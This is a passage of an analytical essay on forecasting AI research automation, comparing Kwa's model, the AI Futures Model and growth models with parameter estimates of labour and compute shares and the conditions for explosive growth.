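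His colleague Sam McCandlish made much the same points that day. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (IT之家) says McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

Kaplan's data, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show large gains in capability with almost no change in pretraining loss. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had losses of 0.904 and 0.902, and scored 127 and 149. If 6.5 points correspond to an increase of one in the natural log of effective compute, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 corresponds to a 30-fold rise in effective compute.

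These gains came largely from reinforcement learning, the training stage in which models practise tasks such as coding and solving scientific problems. Gundlach and colleagues did not study that stage, so scale-dependence in pretraining can't account for the improvement. Reinforcement learning does use compute, however, and we can't tell how much from the published losses. Some of the 30-fold rise may therefore come from extra training compute rather than better software. Before Kaplan published his figures, Ho had noticed the same pattern of capabilities improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thought better data was a more likely explanation than improvements that depend on scale.

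Kaplan's two statements have opposite effects on the estimate of years saved. If software accounts for most progress, research effort has more influence on the date. But if compute is the most important input to research, the labour share, s, is low, so extra labour adds less to research effort. With software at 80% of progress and research effort tripling every year, a tenfold rise in labour saves about ten months if s is 0.5 and about four months if s is 0.2.

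## Two timeline models with explicit labour and compute weights

The conversion to years takes the growth of research labour as given, but two timeline models calculate it. In both, AI takes over more research tasks as it improves, which speeds up research and improves AI further. One model has eight parameters, and the other had 33 when it came out.

### Kwa's model

Thomas Kwa set out the smaller model in February 2026, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development. With the symbols of the basic model, its two equations are

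dA/dt = [H / (1 − f)]^(sλ) × C^((1−s)λ) × A^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = v × ln(C × A / E)

H is the number of human researchers and f is the fraction of tasks that AI can do. Kwa uses a single compute figure, C, as both a research input and training compute, so C × A is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks.

The first equation is the Jones equation with a Cobb-Douglas function for research effort. Its labour input is the number of human researchers multiplied by Amdahl's limit, 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks AI does. The limit applies because AI does its tasks almost instantly and people work only on the rest. In the second equation, f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 1 but never reaching it, so people always have some work left.

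| Quantity | Assumed value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of the software level, January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Share of tasks AI could do in January 2026, f | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour share, s | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Duplication exponent, λ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
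| Compute | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly, from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

The slowness of automation, 1/v, determines how much effective compute must grow for AI to automate more tasks. Raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes a 4.5-fold increase at the low end of the range for 1/v and a 67-fold increase at the high end.

Kwa drew values at random from these ranges and ran the equations forward. The median date for 99% automation was in 2032 (late 2032 in one part of the note, mid-2032 in another). By 2035, research output was 300 to 3,000 times its starting level in most runs. Kwa deliberately made several assumptions conservative, including the rule that AI never automates everything.

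### Why the labour share hardly moves the date

Kwa varied each parameter in turn and found that the labour share had only a modest effect on the median date. The effect is modest because the share only determines how much weight the growth of each input gets, and both inputs grow quickly, as automation multiplies labour and outside investment multiplies compute.

In a single run with every parameter at the middle of its range, the equations give 99% automation in early 2033. By then the number of human researchers has risen about 12-fold, and automation has multiplied the labour available for each remaining task by about 63. Labour is therefore roughly 740 times its January 2026 level, and compute is about 280 times its level at that date. Research effort has grown about 315-fold with s = 0.12 and about 395-fold with s = 0.35. Moving from the lowest value of s to the highest brings the date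 forward by only two or three months.

If labour had risen 740-fold while compute stayed flat, effort would have risen only 2.2-fold with s = 0.12, but tenfold with s = 0.35. So the share matters much more when one input grows without the other.

The difficulty exponent β and the slowness of automation, 1/v, have larger effects. Fixing β at 0.9 moves Kwa's median to 2034. The median reaches 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. At 3.6, AI needs 37 times as much effective compute to go from automating half the tasks to automating 73%. Dates after 2036 would therefore require high values of both β and 1/v. Neither parameter describes the mix of labour and compute, and there is little direct evidence on either.

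The model also rules out a software intelligence explosion. When f is close to 1, the labour input grows in proportion to (C × A)^v, so better software feeds back into its own growth with an exponent of sλv. Even at the top of each parameter's range, that exponent is 0.35 × 1 × 0.67, or about 0.23, which is less than the lowest value of β. Software progress on fixed hardware therefore always slows eventually. Most of Kwa's runs still reach enormous gains in software, but only because compute and staff keep growing.

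### Coding, experiments and research taste

The larger model is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027. It divides research labour into coding, which means implementing experiments, and "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and learn from the results. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

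A gain in coding labour goes through several steps before it affects software progress:

1. The model adds up human and AI work on each coding task, then combines the tasks with a CES function. They are strong complements, with ρ = −2 (an elasticity of substitution of one third), so a task that AI can't do soon holds up the others.
2. It takes roughly the square root of total coding labour, to allow for duplicated work.
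3. It combines this with experimental compute to get experiment throughput, X.
4. It multiplies X by research taste to get research effort, which enters the Jones equation.

If L is total coding labour and K is experimental compute, both as multiples of their present levels, the third step is

X = [w × K^(0.65ρ) + (1 − w) × L^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

Labour and compute are therefore weak complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. The exponent of 0.65 separately gives compute diminishing returns.

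The weight w follows from a guess about how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour. The modellers' 90% range for this limit is 2 to 201 times the normal speed. The geometric mean of that range is 20, which implies a w of about 0.63. At today's mix of labour and compute, 1% more coding labour raises throughput by 0.19%, and 1% more compute raises it by 0.41%. Labour's share of the two effects combined is 0.31, which is within the range of shares that Kwa uses.

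The table shows how much faster research becomes, compared with no automation, if AI labour on the automated tasks is unlimited while compute and research taste stay the same. The last column gives the speed-up from Kwa's equations with middle values and the same share of tasks automated.

| Coding tasks automated | Total coding labour | After the square root | Speed of research | Speed in Kwa's model |
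|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 32 times | 5.6 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 99% | 1,000 times | 32 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |

Although one model uses a Cobb-Douglas function and the other has a limit, in both a lab that automates 99% of its coding makes research only about three times faster unless something else improves too. The choice of limit matters more than the shape of the function. A thousandfold rise in coding labour speeds research up 1.3-fold if the limit is 2 and 5.5-fold if it is 201.

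In the model, AI research gets past the compute bottleneck through better research taste. The top one in a thousand human researchers have 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and AI's taste rises with effective compute until it is well above theirs. Because taste multiplies throughput, improving it makes every experiment more valuable and has the same effect as adding both coders and chips. This is why Jaffe and Sherburn's measurements of AI judgement could move the model's date for superintelligence by well over a year.

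### From AI 2027 to the present forecasts

The forecasters' earlier model, from April 2025, used a slightly different milestone called the superhuman coder. With median settings it gave January 2027, or September 2028 on a more conservative assumption about trends. The December 2025 model gave December 2031, a delay of between three and five years. AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference as follows:

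| Change to the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
| Experimental compute added as an input | about 1 year |
| Slower assumed growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| New estimates of other parameters | about 1 year |

The old model counted labour as the only input to software progress, so AI coders could speed up research without more chips. Correcting this accounts for one of the five years. The largest change had several causes. The old model effectively assumed that software doesn't get harder to improve, so a lab that doubled its research speed would double its rate of progress forever. It also overestimated how much early AI systems speed up research, and a bug caused about half of that error.

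The forecasters then moved their dates earlier again as new evidence arrived. They publish their own forecasts alongside the model's output, adjusting for things the model leaves out. In December, for example, Eli Lifland set his median about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
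|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone than an Automated Coder, so the table understates how far the dates have moved. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up their software engineers.

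The second of these assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast in August, that the speed-up minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

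The November change was much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combined METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of that was due to AI, and concluded that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

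Keeping only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the date later, because it implied slower growth between the two months. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating staff's own estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

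Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks they have moved too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### If compute stops growing, or labour jumps

Neither team has published a run in which compute stops growing or total research labour suddenly rises a hundredfold. Kwa's model is small enough that we can calculate both cases. The next table uses middle values for everything except the labour share.

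| Scenario | s = 0.12 | s = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and staff grow as Kwa assumes | 99% automation in early 2033 | two or three months earlier |
| Compute stops growing in January 2029 | about 2100 | early 2060s |
| Labour rises a hundredfold in January 2026, then grows as before | about 6 months earlier than in the first row | about 19 months earlier than in the first row |

A halt in compute delays the milestone by decades because it stops the growth of both experiments and training runs. AI would then need to gain about 1,500-fold from better software alone, while each improvement is harder to find than the last. The exact dates in that row mean little, since they assume that human staff keep growing by 10% a year for decades, but the difference between the columns is still informative. The labour share changes the date by a few months when compute is growing and by almost four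 decades when it isn't.

The hundredfold rise in labour refers to workers who can do everything a human researcher can. In Kwa's model, a hundred times as many copies of today's AI would make no difference, because AI is already fast enough at the tasks it can do. Automation would raise labour a hundredfold only if it took over nearly all the remaining tasks, raising f from 37.5% to 99.4%.

In the AI Futures Model, a hundredfold rise in total coding labour makes research about 2.1 times as fast before research taste improves, or 1.2 to 3.3 times as fast across the range of limits. As in Kwa's model, adding copies of an AI system that can do only half the coding tasks would speed up research much less. The effect on the forecast date depends on how soon AI's research taste improves, and no published run isolates that effect.

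The published result closest to a compute freeze covers the period after AI has automated all AI research. AI Futures Project asked whether better research taste could keep progress accelerating without more compute or better coding. In the median case it could not, and each doubling in AI's contribution to research speed took 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take 26 months, compared with ten months at a constant pace. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. A compute freeze before full automation would be more damaging, because the lab would still need human coders and researchers while it looked for the missing capabilities.

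The August update made compute cuts easier to study. It simulates the leading company's training runs, so new software ideas help only after the company has trained a model with them. This change also lowered the forecast chance of a very fast acceleration. But AI Futures Project had not updated its assumptions about compute and staff growth since December, and co-author Halstead had become more optimistic about investment in the meantime.

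### The dispute over Cobb-Douglas

Kwa asked Lifland why the AI Futures Model used complements when its plausible range for ρ included zero, the value at which the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. Lifland answered that a Cobb-Douglas function gives infinite progress if compute becomes infinite while labour stays the same, which is implausible.

Kwa finds it less implausible. A lab with infinite compute might take only days or weeks to build superintelligence, which would already be a 100- to 1,000-fold speed-up. It might then take months to develop algorithms that would take people billions of years with today's compute. This is hard to assess because nobody has experience of anything similar. A function can also be wrong at infinity and still work well over the range that matters.

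Kwa's other, more useful reply is that the ratio of labour to compute changes by only 10- to 100-fold over the forecast period, so the choice of function has little effect on the date. The AI Futures modellers accept this for Kwa's model but not for theirs. In their model, AI can automate all coding. Coding labour can then grow far faster than experimental compute, which makes complementarity matter much more. Cobb-Douglas is therefore a reasonable approximation for forecasting when 99% automation will arrive, but a poor one for forecasting what happens once people are no longer needed.

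### Judgement and evidence

Most of the numbers in both models are guesses. Kwa took the ranges from other timeline models and from asking around, and spent about 15 hours on the project. AI Futures Project says that only some of its values have an empirical basis. Kwa started from the AI Futures Model, so the similar dates the two models gave that winter don't independently confirm each other. The three methods in the August update also gave much the same date for the Automated Coder, but the same three people chose the inputs, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

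The random draws also understate the uncertainty, because they vary the parameters but not the equations. The AI Futures modellers thought Kwa's results gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that a considered view would be less certain. Their own model can be extremely sensitive to a single assumption. Kwa points out that one parameter, which controls whether successive doublings of AI's time horizon get easier, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In December, Kokotajlo found that replacing an accelerating trend with a steady one delayed the forecast by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent models, even the steady trend gave 2030.

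In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the time-horizon trend overstates what AI can do in practice. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. The length of the tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This is a good reason to distrust dates that depend on the trend. It is a weaker objection to Kwa's model, which doesn't use time horizons, and to the August method based on engineers' productivity.

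Neither model could be tested properly on past data. Kwa thinks such a test is probably infeasible, because the model mainly describes automation and AI did very little research before 2025. METR's investigation of Anthropic provides a rough first test, and both models did badly if its estimates are right. With middle parameter values, Kwa's equations imply that AI speeds up software progress only 1.2-fold by the end of October 2026. Setting all the relevant parameters to their most favourable values gives about 1.8-fold. But the 1.7-fold figure for Anthropic covers overall progress, including gains from training compute, so the effect on software alone would have to be larger.

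The test is far from decisive, however. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its effect would be only about 1.3-fold, much closer to what Kwa's model gives. The gap would also shrink if, as Tadepalli argues, growth in research compute explains much of the acceleration.

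If the models were wrong, the error may not lie in the labour share. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's staff said they were on average about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as they would be without AI. With the exponent on labour at the middle of Kwa's range, a 12-fold gain makes software progress 1.7 times as fast. With middle values, Kwa's model doesn't reach a 12-fold gain until mid-2029. Taken at face value, the survey suggests that AI has taken over research tasks almost three years earlier than the model predicts, while extra labour speeds up progress about as much as Kwa assumed. Staff probably exaggerate, as they seem to have done in earlier surveys. If their true gain is only threefold, the same exponent makes software progress less than 1.3 times as fast.

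In November, Lifland and colleagues tried to work out why their model had missed the acceleration, but reached no firm conclusion. Lorica also notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is mild evidence against the lowest limits in the AI Futures Model, at which a shortage of experiments would already have made extra coding labour almost useless.

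## Research capital in a growth model, with estimates from computer vision

Both timeline models take the growth of compute as given. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) instead uses a growth model in which output funds research capital. It also provides the first detailed estimates of how much labour and compute contribute to AI research. It concludes that growth speeds up when research depends more on compute, the opposite of what happens when hardware is fixed.

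### Estimates from 151 vision models

The data cover 151 deep-learning models published between 2012 and 2021. Each model either classified images or located objects in them, using the ImageNet dataset for the first task and Microsoft's COCO dataset for the second.

Besiroglu and colleagues measured the level of technology as the odds that a model is right. Raising accuracy from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to 84% (5.25 to 1) is therefore a 31% advance. They compared each model with the baseline models that other papers of the time were trying to beat.

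Besiroglu and colleagues estimated compute from details in the papers, either by counting the arithmetic operations in training or by multiplying training time by the speed of the chips. Labour was harder to estimate, because a list of authors doesn't show how good they are. The team trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict each paper's later citations and the rank of the journal or conference that published it. The inputs were mainly the authors' past publications and citations, and the ranking and grant income of their institutions. The network compressed these inputs into a single number, which the team used as its measure of "human capital". For papers the network had not seen, this number explained more than 55% of the variation in citations and publication rank, four to five times as much as common measures such as the number of past publications.

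The regression then compared models from the same year, on the assumption that the teams behind them could draw on the same published ideas. It estimated how much more progress a team made with 1% more compute or 1% more human capital. The ranges below cover versions of the regression with and without a time trend.

| Task | Models in regression | Exponent on compute | Exponent on human capital | Implied capital share |
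|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 96 | 0.11–0.14 | 0.25–0.35 | 29–31% |
| Object detection | 40 | 0.25 | 0.32–0.35 | 41–44% |
| Both tasks pooled | 136 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.28–0.30 | 34–37% |

The capital share is the compute exponent divided by the sum of the labour and compute exponents. If research teams minimise their costs, it equals compute's share of spending. In the notation used so far, the exponents on labour and compute are sλ and (1 − s)λ, so the pooled estimates imply a labour share s of about 0.65 and a duplication exponent λ of 0.42 to 0.47. With compute fixed, ten times as much human capital would roughly double the speed of progress.

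Besiroglu and colleagues also tested whether a Cobb-Douglas function fits the data. They added a regression term that would be zero if the elasticity of substitution, σ, were 1, and re-estimated it on 10,000 random resamples of the data. The resulting estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1. This supports the function that many forecasters use, but the test relies on an approximation that is accurate only when σ is close to 1, so it could easily misjudge a much lower value.

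### Capital shares in other sciences

Other research uses much less capital. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated from a 2020 survey of American universities that equipment accounted for 3% to 20% of research spending, depending on the field. The figure was 14% in chemistry, 15% in physics and 7% to 11% in branches of engineering, and it averaged about 6% across science and engineering. Even the lowest estimate for computer vision, 29%, is well above all of these figures.

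The comparison mixes two methods, since the vision figures come from a regression and the others from accounts. The university figures also divide equipment by all research spending, including items that are neither wages nor equipment, which makes capital's share look smaller. Still, *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) gets a similar answer with a different method. It measures capital's share as the part of an industry's value added that does not go to employees, and finds about 0.20 for American research organisations and 0.45 for the whole economy.

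Douglas and Verstyuk then applied the 0.20 to AI, using a Cobb-Douglas function of computing power and the number of people in relevant jobs. Computing power doubled about every two years, which with an exponent of 0.20 would by itself double output every ten years. AI papers and patents grew at that rate, but performance on machine-learning benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Without growth in labour, matching the benchmark growth would require a capital share of 0.67 to 0.8.

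Another explanation Douglas and Verstyuk offer is that they underestimated the growth of AI's computing power by assuming that AI used a constant fraction of all computers. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had revenue equal to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. Benchmark scores alone can't distinguish a larger compute share from faster growth in compute.

### Do the vision estimates apply to frontier labs?

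Based on the labs' accounts, the compute share appears to be between 0.59 and 0.87, compared with 0.29 to 0.44 for the vision models. Part of the gap may be real, because a university team training an image classifier in 2015 was very different from a company that spends billions on chips. If σ were 1 everywhere, the growth in scale would not have changed the share, but labs may work differently from academic teams, and σ may not be 1 for them. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the labs' own figures for staff and compute, but their two estimates contradict each other.

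Besiroglu and colleagues also counted only the compute used in each model's final training run, leaving out earlier trial runs. They point out that this does not bias their estimate if final runs are a constant fraction of total compute, and that if the fraction varies at random, the true compute exponent is higher than their estimate. A more basic problem is that their exponent partly measures the benefit of training for longer, which in timeline models is part of training compute, not the compute share.

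The measure of human capital has no natural unit, and nobody knows whether doubling the network's score always means doubling the amount of research labour. The pooled capital share of 34% assumes that it does. If a doubled score meant four times as much labour, the exponent on labour would be half as large and the capital share would be 51%. If it meant only 1.4 times as much, the share would be 21%.

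Other differences between the vision papers and frontier research are easier to describe than to correct for:

- Computer vision had plenty of labelled data. Compute is probably less useful where data are scarce.
- Papers that report their compute may be the ones that used a lot of it, or used it well.
- The regression assumes that every team shares the same ideas, while frontier labs keep many of theirs secret.

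The estimates are therefore useful evidence that AI research relies more on capital than most science does, but they are a poor source for the labour share of a present-day lab, which can be estimated more directly from spending data.

### A model in which output buys research capital

In the growth model, A is the technology of the whole economy and K is physical capital, of which research uses a fixed fraction. Labour L grows at the same rate n as the population. People save a constant fraction of output and invest it in new capital. Technology follows the Jones equation with a Cobb-Douglas function for research effort:

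dA/dt = L^(sλ) × K^((1−s)λ) × A^(1−β)

Besiroglu and colleagues write β for the exponent on capital, whereas here β is still the difficulty exponent.

As in the earlier formula for r, steady growth requires

β × g_A = sλ × n + (1 − s)λ × g_K

In the long run, capital grows as fast as output, because a constant fraction of output pays for it. Output grows at n + g_A, since there are more workers and each one produces more. Substituting n + g_A for g_K and rearranging gives

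g_A = λ × n / (β − (1 − s)λ)

A larger capital share 1 − s makes the denominator smaller, so technology grows faster. Better technology raises output, which pays for more research capital, and that capital improves technology further. If (1 − s)λ were as large as β, the model would have no steady growth rate and growth would keep accelerating.

To predict the effect of deep learning, Besiroglu and colleagues supposed that all American research became as capital-intensive as computer vision. They set β to 0.5 and the exponent on labour to 0.4, based on earlier studies of research in general. If the labour force grows by 1% a year, the pooled capital share implies productivity growth of 2.1% to 2.4% a year. The capital share for image classification alone implies 1.6% to 1.8%, and the share for object detection alone implies 3.1% to 3.9%. American productivity grew by an average of 1.2% a year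 between 1948 and 2021, and by 0.8% a year after 2000.

The prediction uses the capital share from the vision data but not the exponents. Keeping labour's exponent at 0.4 while raising capital's share to 34% requires a capital exponent of 0.21, but the measured exponent was 0.145. Using both measured exponents gives growth of only 1.2% to 1.5%. The same model gives 0.9% for a science with a capital share of 6%, so growth still rises by between a third and two thirds, whereas the headline figures imply that it more than doubles.

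The difficulty exponent, β, matters even more. With β at 0.8, the 2.1–2.4% prediction falls to 1.0–1.1%, and with β at 0.3, it rises to 7–10%. The earlier studies that Besiroglu and colleagues reviewed imply values of β from −0.44 to 0.98, a range that includes both.

The formula also gives only the steady-state growth rate. With the same parameters and ordinary depreciation rates, the economy would take more than a century to close half the gap between its actual growth rate and the steady-state rate. The result is therefore a poor guide to the next few decades, even if deep learning spread through all of science immediately.

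### Why the effect of the compute share reverses

Two kinds of research could both have λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5 but differ in capital's share. The exponents on labour and capital are 0.4 and 0.1 if capital's share is 20%, and 0.3 and 0.2 if it is 40%.

| Scenario | Capital share 20% | Capital share 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Labour rises tenfold, capital fixed | progress 2.5 times as fast | progress 2.0 times as fast |
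| Labour grows 1% a year, capital fixed | long-run growth of 0.8% a year | long-run growth of 0.6% a year |
| Labour grows 1% a year, capital grows with output | long-run growth of 1.25% a year | long-run growth of 1.67% a year |

The last two rows have the same exponents and the same growth in labour, and differ only in whether capital can accumulate. That difference reverses the effect of a larger capital share.

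The capital share is the weight of capital's growth in the growth of research effort, so raising it makes research effort grow faster if capital is growing faster than labour, and slower if capital is growing more slowly. If hardware is fixed, capital does not grow. In the growth model, capital grows at n + g_A, which is always faster than labour's growth rate of n.

The sign therefore changes because of the assumption that output can buy more capital but not more people. Trammell and Korinek use the same assumption to explain why most technology so far has made workers more productive. They reason that labour is the scarcer input, so inventions that save it are the most profitable. In a lab with AI researchers and fixed hardware, labour is instead the input that grows, so a large labour share helps.

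However, letting capital accumulate does not always reverse the effect. Suppose AI causes a one-time tenfold increase in research labour while the number of workers in the rest of the economy stays the same. A larger capital share weakens the initial boost from labour but strengthens the later feedback through output. When λ and β are equal, as in the table, these two effects cancel, and technology is eventually ten times higher with either share.

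If β is 0.4 instead, so that the return to research, λ/β, is above 1, technology ends up 22 times higher with a capital share of 20% and 32 times higher with a share of 40%. If β is 1, the figures are 2.8 times with the smaller share and 2.4 times with the larger one. A larger capital share therefore raises the long-run gain in technology from a jump in AI labour only if the return to research is above 1.

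New chips and data centres take years to build, so the results for fixed hardware are more relevant to a milestone a year or two away, and the growth model is more relevant to longer periods.

Capital per researcher keeps rising in the growth model, so if σ is below 1, the number of people eventually limits research. In the example, growth would then settle at 1% a year for both kinds of research.

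### Do ideas get harder to find?

The growth formula multiplies everything by n, so if the population stops growing, technology eventually stops growing too. This property follows from a β above zero, and economists call models that have it semi-endogenous. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* (2025), Philip Trammell points out that nearly all forecasts of AI's effect on growth, including his own review with Korinek, rely on semi-endogenous models. He worries that forecasters have settled on this view of growth partly by accident.

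The main alternative is a group of "second-wave" models. They address the same puzzle, which is why economic growth has not sped up even though the number of researchers has grown enormously over the past century. In these models, a larger population develops more products, so the research effort on each one stays the same. Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects*, which presented the first of these models, describes the result as a greater variety of solutions to similar problems. With a constant number of researchers, each product can keep improving at a constant rate, so growth continues even if the population doesn't grow.

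The strongest evidence for a positive β is the growing research effort behind individual technologies such as computer chips. But Trammell argues that this evidence is inconclusive, because companies may switch to a new product when the old one becomes too hard to improve.

*Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) presents a model based on that idea. Ideas run out within each product line, but new lines keep replacing the old ones. For example, engineers improved film cameras until few improvements were left, and then the digital camera made new ones possible in sensors and software. In the model, fitted to data on American businesses, a fall in population growth from 1% to zero reduces growth in output per person only from 2% to 1.78%. In Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, the same fall would eventually reduce productivity growth to zero.

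The result depends on the assumption that a new product's starting quality is proportional to the average quality of existing products. If new products started at a fixed quality instead, average quality would stop growing and the model would become semi-endogenous again.

Trammell replies to the second-wave school that its models imply an absurd amount of waste. If growth is slow because researchers are spread across too many products, a country could grow far faster by concentrating them on a few. In almost all of these models, shrinking the range of products quickly enough would produce unlimited output in almost no time. Any government or large company could have tried a version of this, and it is hard to believe that nobody noticed. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that permanently cutting product variety to early modern levels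 would be as beneficial as a roughly 100-fold rise in living standards.

A second-wave model can avoid this conclusion if extra researchers working on the same product at the same time achieve very little. Young's model assumes this, and Aghion and colleagues set a maximum speed at which any product can improve, partly in response to Trammell. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* calls severely diminishing returns empirically questionable. On balance, the reply is a persuasive argument that product variety isn't the main reason growth has not accelerated, but it doesn't show that variety plays no part. Trammell himself thinks the rising difficulty of ideas explains most, but not all, of the decline in progress per researcher.

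Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years. They found that patents per unit of research spending had risen on average, but that firms' growth had declined after allowing for growth in their patents. Patents represent different amounts of progress, so this doesn't rule out a positive β in a model where A measures productivity. But if the obstacle is turning ideas into growth, automating research may not remove it.

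The dispute affects predictions about automation. In a standard semi-endogenous model, automating enough of production and research makes growth accelerate dramatically. If Young is right about diminishing returns, even complete automation would make growth accelerate more slowly, because no number of AI researchers could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If past research was as wasteful as the other second-wave models imply, AI researchers could speed up growth just by coordinating better, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell considers this much less plausible.

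Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that research capital speeds up growth, and this conclusion does not depend entirely on the semi-endogenous view. They cite a 1999 model by Peter Howitt, from the second-wave school, in which capital investment also raises growth permanently. But their figures do depend on the semi-endogenous view, because they come from a formula in which growth is proportional to n. The disagreement between the two views is smaller for a single lab improving a single kind of software, because Aghion and colleagues also assume that improvements within a product line run out. They would add that a new kind of AI system, like the digital camera, could make progress easier again.

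## Growth models that include chips and the wider economy

In the growth model fitted to computer vision, a larger compute share speeds up growth because output buys more computers. That model has only one kind of research, but chips also improve through research, and AI may eventually do part of that research too. Davidson and colleagues model several research fields, where progress in one helps the others. *GATE* (2025), a simulation from Epoch AI, traces investment in AI through the world economy.

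### A network of research fields

The version of the network model that matters most for AI has three research fields (software, chips and general technology) and a sector that produces goods. They affect one another as follows:

- Better software gets more work out of each chip.
- Better chips provide more computation per dollar.
- Better general technology raises the output of the whole economy.
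- Higher output pays for more capital, including more chips.

The supply of AI labour, X, is the product of the software level, the computation per dollar of chips, and the amount spent on chips. AI labour does some of the tasks in each research field and in goods production, and people do the rest.

Suppose X rises by 1% while the number of people stays the same. In a field where AI does a share f of the tasks, a Cobb-Douglas function gives a rise of f per cent in research effort. If the duplication exponent λ is 1, the field's technology eventually rises by f/β per cent, at which point the greater difficulty of further research has used up the extra effort. Better software and better chips add directly to X. Better general technology raises output, as does AI labour in goods production, and higher output brings an equal rise in capital, which adds to X as well. The original 1% therefore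 leads to a further rise, in per cent, of

f_software/β_software + f_chips/β_chips + f_general/β_general + f_goods

If this sum is 0.5, the first 1% brings another 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, for a total of 2%. The condition for explosive growth is a sum above 1, which makes each round larger than the one before, so growth keeps accelerating.

If chips and capital are held fixed, only the first term remains. When AI does all the software research, the condition becomes 1/β > 1, the same as for a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

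### How much automation is enough?

The model's thresholds correspond to difficulty exponents of about 1 for software and 0.2 for chips. Fully automating software research would therefore add 1 to the sum, and fully automating chip research would add 5. General technology and goods production add about 1.7 between them. The share of tasks that AI must do is 1 divided by the total:

| Where AI does research or production | Sum at full automation | Share needed for explosive growth | Share needed if chip research adds 2.5 instead of 5 |
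|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.7 | 13% | 19% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% | 29% |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% | 40% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100%, borderline | 100%, borderline |

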